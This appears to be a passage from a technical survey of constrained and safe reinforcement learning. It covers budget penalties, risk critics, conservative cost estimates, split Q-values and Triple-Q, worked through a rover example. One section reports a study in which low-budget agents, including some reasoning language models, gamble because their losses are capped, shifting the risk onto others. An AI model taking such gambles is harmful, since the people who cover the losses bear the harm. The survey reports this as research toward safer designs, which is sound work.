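An example with three routes and a cost limit of 4 illustrates the difference. Two routes earn 8 and cost 5, while the third earns 3 and costs 3. The agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. With a Lagrangian penalty, it prefers the third route only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5, because the penalty applies to that route too. With the new penalty, $\lambda$ only has to exceed 1.

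Either way, the agent then earns an average of 4 at an average cost of 3.4. If the limit applies to the average, it could take the lower-cost route half the time and earn 5.5. The new penalty makes the agent safe at a lower setting, but still tends to push it to one extreme or the other.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always satisfies an expected budget. It is sufficient that

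$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{hard}}}{d - m},$$

where $R_{\text{free}}$ is the best reward without a limit and $R_{\text{hard}}$ is the best reward under a hard budget. To find $m$, count the cost of every run over budget as zero and take the highest average cost that any policy can reach. For the rover with a budget of 4, the formula gives $(6-5)/(4-3.5) = 2$. A rover with this penalty earns 5, although an average limit would let it earn 6. The bound is also useless if some policy always spends exactly the whole budget, since the denominator is then zero.

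A different penalty corresponds to a different constraint. If the penalty applies only to the amount over budget, the best policy also solves a problem with a limit on the average overspend, the kind Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested on CarGoal1. However, a designer who picks $\lambda$ does not know in advance which limit it corresponds to.

On two Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with an average limit of 15, Jiang and colleagues' agent earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit. The penalty may not fully explain this result, because the agent also used a cost critic to avoid actions predicted to take the total over budget. In a gridworld, penalties of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a penalty of 0.001 had little effect.

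### One policy for many average budgets

Boutilier and Lu introduced the budgeted MDP in 2016, treating the budget as an adjustable limit on expected future cost. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to large problems with unknown transition probabilities.

At each step, the agent's policy chooses an action and an allowance for the expected cost of the remaining steps. The agent does not subtract what it actually uses from its budget. With an average budget of 3 units, the rover could drive fast in the first stage, which uses 2 units on average, and set an allowance of 1 for the second. It would then drive slowly in the second stage, whether the first had used 1 unit or 3. Its runs would use 3 units on average, but half of them would use 4.

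Carrara and colleagues' algorithm, budgeted fitted-Q (BFTQ), learns from batches of recorded experience. It estimates expected reward and expected cost separately for each action and allowance. To choose an action, it looks for the mixture with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is within the allowance $\beta$. It never needs to mix more than two options. If their expected costs are $q_1$ and $q_2$, with $\beta$ in between, it chooses the more expensive one with probability

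$$p = \frac{\beta - q_1}{q_2 - q_1}.$$

A rover with a budget of 1.5 units for its last stage would drive fast with probability $(1.5-1)/(2-1) = 50\%$. BFTQ can therefore find the partly random policies that a fixed penalty misses. During training, it samples starting budgets at random from the whole range, so the designer can later change the limit without retraining.

BFTQ has weaker theoretical support than ordinary Q-learning. Updates based on the usual Bellman equation shrink errors in the Q-values, which guarantees that repeated updates converge. Carrara and colleagues prove that budgeted updates can magnify errors. The algorithm still converged in their experiments on a simulated spoken-dialogue system and a driving task.

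### When running out ends the run

In some problems, running out of a resource ends the run, as when a video-game character loses all its health. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) study this as reinforcement learning with knapsack constraints in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*. Each run starts with a full budget of each resource and stops when it exceeds any of those budgets. An earlier knapsack setting had a single budget for all the runs together, which suits a research grant better than a battery that is recharged before each run.

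Adding the remaining budgets to the state makes the problem much larger. A problem with 50 states and 100 possible levels of charge has 5,000 combinations, and with three such resources it has 50 million. If an agent learned about each combination separately, its regret (the reward it loses while learning) could grow with the square root of the number of budget combinations, which is a factor of 1,000 for three resources.

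Chen and colleagues avoid most of this because what an action uses is subtracted from the budget in the same way at every budget level. The agent only has to learn how much each action uses in each state, and can apply that to any remaining budget. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of budget levels. This is a theoretical result, and computing the policy still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of resources. A neural network does not need a table of every combination, but Sootla and colleagues expect the extra inputs to make learning less efficient, though they did not test more than one constraint.

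Chen and colleagues describe the budget as a hard constraint, but the step that ends a run can still exceed it. Suppose the rover has no emergency reserve and its trip ends when it overspends. With 1 unit left in the last stage, it would lose no future reward by overspending, so it should drive fast and earn 3 instead of 1. Even if it earned nothing for a stage it could not finish, driving fast would earn 1.5 on average, still more than 1. The rover would therefore overspend in 25% of runs.

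The result can change if the trip continues after this stage. Suppose a charger follows this stage, and the rest of the trip is worth $V$. Driving slowly is then worth $1 + V$ and driving fast is worth $3 + V/2$, so the rover should drive slowly if $V$ is greater than 4. The possible loss of this future reward has the same effect as the explicit penalty.

### How the threat of depletion changes an agent's choices

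Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this effect in general. In their model, the budget is the agent's accumulated reward instead of a separate resource, and the run ends when it reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than it has, a property they call limited liability.

They prove that three patterns can arise even though the agent's only aim is to maximise its expected total reward:

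- With a large budget, it chooses the action with the highest average reward and ignores the risk of ruin.
- With a small budget and many steps left, it prefers safe actions, because ruin would cost it many future rewards.
- With a small budget and few steps left, it gambles, because it has little future reward to lose and does not bear the full loss.

One example is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays \$1, while the gold coin wins or loses \$10 with equal probability. Gold is worse on average, since its expected payoff is zero. But a player with \$1 and three rounds left should start with gold, because the expected final total is then about \$6.88, compared with \$6.50 when starting with silver. With ten rounds left, the player should start with silver.

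Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave this game to five language models, as an illustration rather than a statistical test. Three reasoning models from 2025 chose gold with three rounds left and silver with ten. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver with three rounds left as well. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver in both cases.

Gambling is a problem if someone else has to cover the loss, such as a company that owes money after its trading agent goes bankrupt. In this model, a larger penalty for the bad outcome may have no effect, because the agent's loss is already capped at its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding safer alternatives or having the agent plan further ahead. Rewarding alternatives is guaranteed to work only if they cannot lead to the same bad outcome. Because a CMDP separates cost from reward, the designer can also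 use a penalty that is not capped by the remaining budget, like the one in Sauté RL. Such a penalty can make the rover drive slowly even on its last stage.

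## How does an agent learn its risk of overspending?

An agent that sees its remaining budget can learn to be careful from a penalty, but its Q-values then combine reward and penalties in a single number. When the rover has 1 unit left and the penalty is 10, driving fast has a Q-value of −2, and the rover can't tell from that number alone that its chance of overspending is 50%. A risk function separately estimates this chance, or the expected future cost. The agent can learn it from experience, much as it learns to predict reward. Learning it is hard because violations are often rare and estimation errors tend to make actions look safer than they are.

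### Risk as a second value

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider problems with error states that end the run, such as dangerously high pressure in a chemical plant. They define the risk of a state as the probability that the policy will ever reach an error state from there:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\big(s_t \text{ is an error state for some } t \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big).$$

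For the rover, an error state is any state with a negative remaining budget.

This probability can be written as an expected total cost. If a run is charged 1 for reaching an error state and nothing otherwise, its total is either 1 or 0, and the average over runs is the risk. Risk therefore has its own Bellman equation, without discounting:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho^\pi(s'), \qquad \rho^\pi(s') = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\rho^\pi(s',a'),$$

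where $\rho^\pi(s')$ is fixed at 1 for error states and at 0 for states where the run ends safely. If the rover always drives fast, its risk in the second stage is 50% with 1 unit left and zero with 3 units left. Its risk at the start is the average of these, 25%.

The goal is to earn as much as possible while keeping the risk below a limit $\omega$. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent maximises

$$\xi V^\pi(s) - \rho^\pi(s),$$

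where $V^\pi$ is expected reward and $\xi$ is its weight. Without discounting, this is equivalent to a penalty of $1/\xi$ for reaching an error state. The agent searches for the right weight as follows:

1. Set $\xi = 0$ and learn the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds $\omega$, the limit is probably out of reach.
2. Raise $\xi$ slightly and continue learning from the existing estimates.
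3. Repeat until the risk exceeds $\omega$, then keep the best policy that met the limit.

When a Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, the agent begins with a policy that ignores cost and approaches the limit from above. Starting from the safest policy seems preferable, but the agent still has to learn that policy and may reach many error states while doing so.

The search can also miss the best policy, because a single weight has the same weakness as a fixed penalty. The rover's threshold penalty of 4 corresponds to $\xi = 0.25$. Below this weight the rover takes no risk, and above it the risk is 25%, so no weight uniquely selects a policy with a risk of 10%. With a limit of 10%, the search finds a policy with a reward of 5 instead of 5.4. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable, and accept that the result may not be optimal.

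They tested the method on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. At each of 16 steps, the agent sets the outflow, which should stay close to 0.8. The inflow is random, and the tank level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The table compares their agent with a 2002 optimisation method that assumes normally distributed inflows, using the total squared deviation from the target outflow (lower is better). The figures for the learning agents are averages over ten training runs.

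| Method | At most 20% of runs violate the limits | At most 10% violate the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier optimisation method | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learning agent that observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learning agent that fixes all outflows in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The earlier method also fixes its outflows in advance, so the last row is the fairer comparison, and its results are mixed. Much of the improvement in the second row comes from observing the tank level. Still, the learning agent needs no model of the inflows. In a harder version that also limits chemical concentrations, the agent's lowest risk was 6.2%, so it could not have met a 5% limit.

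### Predicting a probability or a cost

Modern methods usually predict one of two quantities: the probability of a violation or the expected future cost. The agent can learn either one in the same way as an ordinary Q-value, with a temporal-difference update towards a target $y$ after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and the state $s$ includes the remaining budget $b$. The two targets are

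$$y_{\text{prob}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b' < 0,\\ Q_{\text{prob}}(s',a') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad\quad y_{\text{cost}} = c + \gamma\, Q_{\text{cost}}(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action and both future terms are zero once the run is over. When the rover drives fast in the last stage with 1 unit left, the probability target is 0 or 1 and the cost target is 1 or 3. Over many attempts, the estimates settle around 0.5 and 2.

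Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, instead learn the probability of staying safe throughout a longer behaviour, such as driving to the next intersection. Their target is

$$y = p(s,a)\,\big[\beta(s') + (1 - \beta(s'))\,\hat{P}(s')\big],$$

where $p(s,a)$ is the probability that the current step is safe, $\beta(s')$ is the chance that the behaviour ends at the next state, and $\hat{P}(s')$ is the current estimate for the rest of it. Every target lies between 0 and 1, so in a table of estimates each entry remains a valid probability. Ascari and colleagues also prove that if no behaviour lasts longer than $N$ steps, applying the exact update $N$ times gives the correct answer from any starting estimate.

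In a simulated city, the agent used these estimates to choose risky behaviours less often. On the larger map, it had 83% fewer violations during training than a Lagrangian agent with the same behaviours, and almost none if it learned the estimates beforehand. However, hand-written rules and perfect sensors supplied the safety of each step, so the agent only had to learn how those risks combine.

Expected future cost is a natural quantity to learn when the budget limits an average. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) adds it to the cost already incurred in the run and compares the sum with the limit. This check can be too lenient for a budget that every run must meet. If the rover had 2 units left, driving fast would pass because it uses 2 on average, but it would overspend half the time. Discounting future costs makes the check even more lenient.

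### Current risk and least achievable risk

The risk of an action also depends on what the agent does next. If the rover drives fast in the first stage, its risk is 25% if it will always drive fast, but zero if it will then act as safely as possible. The first figure is the risk under the current policy. The second is the least achievable risk, which replaces the average over next actions with a minimum:

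$$\rho^{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} \rho^{\min}(s',a').$$

The risk under the current policy shows whether that policy meets the limit. It changes whenever the policy does, so a learned estimate is always slightly out of date. The least achievable risk shows whether the agent can still meet the limit. It does not depend on the current policy, but the agent's actual risk can be higher unless something makes it act safely. Jansen and colleagues' δ-shield relies on the least achievable risk, so the risks it permits can add up.

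*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) draws a related distinction between safe and feasible states. A state is safe if it meets every constraint now, and feasible if the current policy will keep meeting them. A rover that reaches the second stage with 1 unit left is in a safe state, but that state isn't feasible if its policy is to always drive fast.

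### Why learned estimates are often too low

An agent can underestimate its risk when violations are rare. If an action causes a violation 1% of the time, an agent that tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no violations, and may then estimate the risk as zero.

Another reason is that choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates favours the ones that are too low. Suppose two actions each cost 2 units, and each estimate is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, with equal probability. The lower estimate is 1.5 three quarters of the time and 2.5 otherwise, so it averages 1.75 even though neither estimate is biased. Temporal-difference learning then passes this error back to earlier states. The same bias arises without an explicit minimum, because a policy trained to reduce estimated cost shifts towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

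*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' cost estimates in CPO and in a Lagrangian method with PID control against average costs over 1,000 runs of the current policy. It found consistent and significant underestimation in several environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found severe underestimation in a Lagrangian method that reuses data from older policies.

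Wu and colleagues point out that such errors matter more for cost than for reward. An agent still ranks its actions correctly if all its reward estimates or all its cost estimates are 1 too low. But when the cost estimates are 1 too low, a policy that costs 4 appears to meet a limit of 3, so the Lagrange multiplier stays the same or falls when it should rise.

### Conservative critics

The usual remedy is to make the cost critic err on the high side. Wu and colleagues train several critics with different initial weights on the same data and use

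$$\hat{Q}_{\text{cost}} = \text{mean} + k \cdot \text{standard deviation}.$$

If four critics predict costs of 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45. With $k = 0.5$, the agent adds half a standard deviation to the mean, which gives an estimate of about 2.2. A larger $k$ is safer but rules out more good policies. Wu and colleagues therefore modify the Lagrangian so that the policy changes less near a good solution. The agent then collects more data there, the critics' predictions get closer together, and the added margin shrinks.

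*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four estimates, which would be 2.6 here, and describes this as a heuristic. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, combine conservative cost estimates with a limit on the cost of exploring. But all four critics can agree and still be wrong, since their training data may include fast driving only on easy ground.

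Another approach is to raise the estimates for unfamiliar actions directly. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic of failure probability by minimising

$$w\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

The last term is the ordinary prediction error. The first term lowers the risk estimates for actions in the recorded data and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. Where the policy repeats the recorded actions, the two effects cancel, so mainly new actions look riskier. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

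Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this method on five simulated robot tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. It reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. CPO and an agent with an ensemble of critics also reached failure rates near zero, but took longer.

They also prove a high-probability upper bound on the probability of failure after each update. In practice, the agent still failed quite often early in training, even with a limit of zero, because the critic was not yet accurate. Failure rates fell below the limits after about 500 runs.

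*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that learn from a fixed dataset, raising cost estimates for both unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

Gao and colleagues instead have the agent store recent states in which it incurred a cost, and add an extra cost whenever it comes close to one of them. The extra cost grows if the critic has been underestimating costs and shrinks if it has been overestimating them. They report far fewer violations at similar reward. However, this approach suits occasional costs, such as collisions, better than battery use. Every stage of the rover's trip uses charge, so the memory would mark all of them as dangerous.

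### Learning from runs that went wrong

An agent can also treat risk prediction as a classification problem. The obvious approach is to label each action as safe or unsafe, but an action that ended well once may end badly next time. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid the need for safe examples. They train a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs that led to unsafe states from pairs drawn from all runs. If $F$ is the classifier's output, then

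$$\text{risk} = \frac{F}{1 - F}.$$

Suppose a pair occurs 100 times in the data, 20 of them in runs that ended in a violation. The classifier's training data then includes it 20 times as an unsafe example and 100 times as a general one, so $F = 20/120$ and the formula gives a risk of 20%. The result is a probability only if unsafe examples have the right weight in training. If the designer trained the classifier on equal numbers of both kinds when violations were rare, the formula would greatly overestimate the risk.

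The agent subtracts a multiple of the predicted risk from its reward, and ends a training run early if the risk exceeds 90%. Zhang and Guo estimate how early this happens by assuming that risk rises steadily along an unsafe run. That may be reasonable for a robot losing its balance, but a single resource-heavy step can use up a budget suddenly.

In tests on four simulated robots that had to avoid falling, the method did slightly worse than the model-based method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* on two robots and better on the other two. It also earned much more reward with fewer falls than two methods based on Lagrangian penalties. The tests used three training runs per robot, and none of the tasks had a cost that accumulated towards a budget.

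### Assigning risk to steps from labels on whole runs

Sometimes a person can tell that a run was unacceptable without being able to state the cost of each step. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a limit on a vehicle's average speed, which no single state can violate.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train an agent when both the cost and the budget are unknown. Their method, TraCeS, learns from runs or parts of runs labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". A neural network estimates the probability $p_t$ that the run is still safe after step $t$, and each step receives the credit

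$$k_t = \frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad k_0 \times k_1 \times \cdots \times k_t = p_t,$$

with $p_{-1} = 1$. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3 in one step, that step has a credit of one third. A step that changes nothing has a credit of 1. The network keeps a summary of the run so far, which it also gives to the policy in place of the unknown remaining budget. The method assumes that the probability never rises, so it could not represent a rover that recharges.

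TraCeS then requires the average sum of $\log k_t$ to be at least $\log 0.9$. If the network is accurate and later steps are not discounted, this ensures that at least 90% of runs are safe. But Low and Kumar do discount later steps, which weakens the guarantee.

The TraCeS experiments used 12 simulated robot tasks with a hidden budget of 25 and eight training runs per task. The table gives the reward for four of these tasks, with average cost in brackets. The first method was given the true costs and budget. The second learned an explicit per-step cost and budget from the labels.

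| Task | PPO-Lagrangian with known costs | Learned costs and budget | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 40.2 (25.3) | 43.2 (16.2) |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 3,097 (20.3) | 2,885 (19.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 2,624 (99.7) | 2,373 (22.4) |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,620 (284.2) | 1,611 (17.1) |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. The explicit model failed on several, perhaps because many combinations of costs and budget fit the same labels. For example, adding 10 to both the total cost and the budget leaves every label unchanged. But TraCeS is meant to keep 90% of runs within the limit, and the average cost does not measure that. TraCeS also needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs on each of the eight Safety Gymnasium and MuJoCo tasks. A script supplied the labels, and people would probably be slower and less consistent.

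The credits are usually concentrated on the step where the total cost reaches 25, or on the few steps after it, although earlier costs also get some credit. This makes them a better record of when a run became unsafe than of what used up the budget.

### When the agent cannot observe everything

All these estimates are harder to learn if the state is partly hidden. An insulin pump, for instance, can measure blood glucose but not a meal that the patient is still digesting. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a short history of observations and actions (24 minutes for the pump) to predict the near-term risk $\hat\rho$ of each possible action.

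Their agent also has five critics of future reward. It combines the highest and lowest of their estimates according to the risk:

$$Q_{\text{gate}} = (1 - \hat\rho)\,Q_{\text{highest}} + \hat\rho\,Q_{\text{lowest}}.$$

If the estimates range from 2 to 6, an action with a risk of 0.1 has a value of 5.6, and one with a risk of 0.2 has a value of 5.2. The agent rules out actions with a risk above 0.25 and chooses the best remaining action. If none remain, it chooses the least risky one.

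Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients over 14 days. With it, adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 80.4% with a standard PID controller and 77.3% with ordinary PPO. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients. Glucose was too low 4.2% of the time, compared with 9.7% with the PID controller and 2.2% with PPO. The method took 144 seconds, while a planner that explicitly tracked the hidden state took 1,351 seconds and had worse results for adults.

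In 98% of steps, the predicted risk and the risk calculated afterwards were on the same side of the 0.25 threshold. This is a limited test because both risks came from the same formula, and the only difference was whether it used the predicted or the actual next glucose response. The predicted risk was also above the threshold in nearly half of all steps, so it is closer to a hazard score than a probability of harm.

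An agent that limits its near-term risk can still exceed its budget, because many small costs can add up beyond the horizon. On a navigation task with a benchmark limit of 25, the agent's average cost was 37, which was below PPO's 110 but still over the limit. On another task it averaged 106. The agent had the best ratio of reward to cost on both tasks, but a good ratio does not show that an agent stayed within its budget.

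## How is a Q-value split into reward and risk?

An agent that estimates risk separately must still weigh it against reward to choose an action. A common approach is to learn two Q-values, $Q_R$ for future reward and $Q_C$ for future cost, and combine them only when the agent acts. If both estimates describe the same fixed policy, this gives exactly the same values as learning a single blended Q-value.

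### Why the split is exact

A Lagrangian method charges the agent $\lambda$ for each unit of cost, so the agent maximises the expected total of $r - \lambda c$. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a fixed $\lambda$, the Q-value of this blended reward is

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi_\lambda(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c_t\Big] = Q^\pi_R(s,a) - \lambda\,Q^\pi_C(s,a),
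\end{aligned}$$

where every run starts in state $s$ with action $a$. The second line uses only the fact that the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so it holds however random the environment is.

If there is no discounting, the same algebra works when $Q_C$ is the probability of overspending, since that is also an expected total. Here are the values for the rover's second stage with 1 unit left and a penalty of 10:

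| Action | Future reward | Risk of overspending | Reward − 10 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drive fast | 3 | 50% | −2 |

The last column contains the Q-values that the rover would learn from a single blended reward.

The general idea comes from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), which divides an agent into subagents, each with its own reward function and Q-values. A central arbitrator adds the subagents' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. In a CMDP, one subagent would handle reward and another would handle cost, weighted by $-\lambda$. Russell and Zimdars argue that this is better than having each subagent only recommend an action. If the rover's reward subagent recommended driving fast and its cost subagent recommended driving slowly, the arbitrator could not tell how much the choice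 of speed affected reward or cost.

### What separate estimates make easier

An engineer can inspect the two estimates and see that the rover avoids driving fast because of the risk, not a low reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use split values in this way to explain an agent's decisions, looking for the smallest set of reward types that accounts for the agent preferring one action to another.

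Splitting the estimates also lets the agent respond sooner when $\lambda$ changes. Suppose the penalty for overspending drops from 10 to 2. With 1 unit left, driving fast is now worth $3 - 2 \times 0.5 = 2$, which is better than driving slowly. An agent with split estimates can calculate this immediately, while one with a single blended estimate still has the old value of −2 and has to relearn it by driving fast, which it rarely does because the action looks bad.

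The benefit is smaller for earlier decisions. With a penalty of 10, the rover estimates that driving fast in the first stage has a reward of 5 and a risk of zero, because it plans to slow down later if its battery is low. With a penalty of 2, it would always drive fast, so the correct estimates are a reward of 6 and a risk of 25%, and the rover has to relearn both. Although $\lambda$ isn't part of the estimates, it still affects them through the agent's later actions.

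### Both estimates must follow the same next action

After each step, the agent moves its two estimates towards the targets

$$y_R = r + \gamma\,Q_R(s',a'), \qquad y_C = c + \gamma\,Q_C(s',a').$$

If both targets use the same action $a'$, then $y_R - \lambda y_C$ is the correct target for the blended Q-value. Applying ordinary Q-learning to each estimate separately would break this condition, because the reward target would use the next action with the highest reward estimate, while the cost target would use the one with the lowest cost estimate.

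Suppose the rover has a hard budget of 4 units. A reward estimate learned without the limit values driving fast in the first stage at $3 + 3 = 6$, which is correct only if the rover drives fast again. A risk estimate learned separately puts the risk at zero, which is correct only if the rover slows down when necessary. No policy achieves both the reward of 6 and zero risk, because a rover that keeps to the limit has to slow down half the time. The true value is therefore 5.

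This error doesn't change the rover's choice in the original example, because driving slowly first is worth only 4. But suppose driving slowly in the first stage earned 2.5 instead of 1. The rover would always have enough charge left to drive fast afterwards, so starting slowly would be worth 5.5. The rover should then start slowly, but the inflated estimate of 6 would lead it to start fast and earn 5.

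Russell and Zimdars found that when each subagent runs Q-learning separately, the overall behaviour is suboptimal. They instead have each subagent use Sarsa, a learning rule that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. All the estimates then describe the same behaviour, and the agent can reach the best overall policy.

Another solution is to use the next action with the highest combined value in every target, whether or not the agent takes that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a version of Q-learning that does this and provably converges to an optimal policy and the correct split values. They point out that many earlier algorithms produced inconsistent values, which are a poor basis for explanations.

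### Triple-Q: a queue that sets the price

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combine split Q-values with a guarantee on total reward and overspending during training. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, has a Q-value for reward, a Q-value for the constraint and a "virtual queue" $Z$, which works like a running tally of overspending. They state the constraint as a minimum on a second kind of reward, but one can rewrite it as a limit on cost. The agent then chooses

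$$a = \arg\max_a \Big[\, Q_R(s,a) - \frac{Z}{\eta}\, Q_C(s,a) \Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a constant, so $Z/\eta$ plays the role of the Lagrange multiplier. After each block of runs, the algorithm updates the queue:

$$Z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; Z + \bar{C} - d + \epsilon\big).$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average estimated cost per run in that block, $d$ is the budget and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The queue grows whenever $\bar{C}$ exceeds $d - \epsilon$.

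The Q-values change after every step, but the queue changes only after every block. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes this design as working on two time scales. If the queue changed too often, the Q-values would not have time to adjust and the algorithm might diverge. If it changed too rarely, the agent would lose reward or exceed its budget for longer than necessary. With $K$ runs in total, each block contains $K^{0.6}$ runs, so a million runs are divided into about 250 blocks of about 4,000. At the start of each block, the algorithm resets its learning rates so that the Q-values can adapt to the queue's new value.

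Wei and colleagues prove that if $K$ is large enough and some policy stays strictly within the budget, Triple-Q's expected total overspending is zero or less. The total reward it loses, compared with the best policy within the budget, grows no faster than $K^{0.8}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This was the first such result for an algorithm with neither a model nor a simulator. Earlier algorithms that learned a model had a tighter bound on lost reward, which grew as $K^{0.5}$, but their bound on overspending grew at the same rate. Under Triple-Q's bound, halving the average reward lost per run takes about 32 times as many runs.

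The guarantee on overspending applies only to the total across all runs, so low spending in later runs can cancel out high spending in earlier ones. Early overspending is likely because Triple-Q begins by assuming that every action has the highest possible reward and no cost, and it gives rarely tried actions a bonus in both estimates. This encourages exploration but tends to underestimate cost, which a conservative cost critic is designed to avoid.

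The guarantee also applies only after a minimum number of runs. For the two-stage rover with an expected budget of 3 units, and rewards and costs rescaled to between 0 and 1, the theorem requires more than $10^{44}$ runs. In practice the algorithm may work much sooner. Wei and colleagues report that it quickly learned safe policies with high reward in a gridworld and, with neural networks, on a continuous control task.

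Training does not produce a single final policy. To get one with a guarantee, the agent would have to store the policies from all $K$ runs and pick one at random before each new run. Wei and colleagues also suggest freezing the two Q-values and continuing to update the queue, which is less demanding but has no guarantee.

### When one cost estimate has two jobs

Triple-Q uses its cost estimates both to choose actions and to set the weight on cost. *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology (Cheng, 2026), examines how this can fail under a limit on CVaR, the average cost of the worst share of runs. It rewrites Borkar and Jain's 2014 algorithm with split Q-values. In this version, the cost estimate ranks the actions, and its value at the start of a run determines whether the weight $\lambda$ rises or falls.

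An error that is the same for every action does not affect the ranking, but it goes straight into the update of $\lambda$. Under a CVaR limit, the error can also grow on the way. The algorithm learns a threshold $\beta$, which the worst share $\alpha$ of runs should exceed, and the probability $V_0$ that a run exceeds it. For a fixed policy and threshold, Cheng proves that the cost estimate at the start converges to

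$$Q_C(s_0) = \Xi - \beta\Big(1 - \frac{V_0}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where $\Xi$ is the CVaR formula evaluated at $\beta$. The last term disappears when $V_0$ equals $\alpha$, but during training it usually does not. In Cheng's single-agent experiment, $\alpha$ was 10%, $\beta$ was about 1.44 and the cost limit was 1.60. If $V_0$ is 9% instead of 10%, the cost estimate is too low by 0.144, or 9% of the limit.

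To fix this, Cheng uses the cost estimate only for choosing actions and updates $\lambda$ from the recorded total costs of up to 8,000 recent runs. In a single-agent test, $\lambda$ averaged about 77 late in training when updated from recorded costs, compared with 0.16 when updated from the cost estimate, which left almost no penalty for cost. The test held $\beta$ at a value where the two methods were certain to give different results, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary training. Still, the fix is easy to adopt, and PPO-Lagrangian already updates its multiplier from the recorded costs of its runs.

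Cheng then tested whether the corrected method could control several agents at once. In a simple taxi simulation, each agent moves between three lanes for 12 steps, and the most rewarding lane is hazardous for part of the way. One learner controls all the agents under a shared limit of 1.60 per agent. A training run passed if its estimates had settled and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was at most 5% over the limit. The last two columns give that average as a percentage of the limit, first with random exploratory actions and then without them.

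| Agents | Training runs that passed | Median episodes needed | Final λ | Worst-10% cost, exploring | Worst-10% cost, not exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 360,000 | 54 | 103% | 104% |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 720,000 | 89 | 103% | 105% |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | None passed in 6 million | 200 (the maximum) | 116% | 104% |

With three agents, training stalled and $\lambda$ stayed at its maximum. Without exploration, however, the three agents exceeded the limit by no more than in runs with one or two agents. The stall therefore shows that the learner failed to converge, but it is weaker evidence that the final policy was unsafe. Exploration may explain part of the difference between the results with and without it, because with more agents, at least one is more likely to take a random action at a given step.

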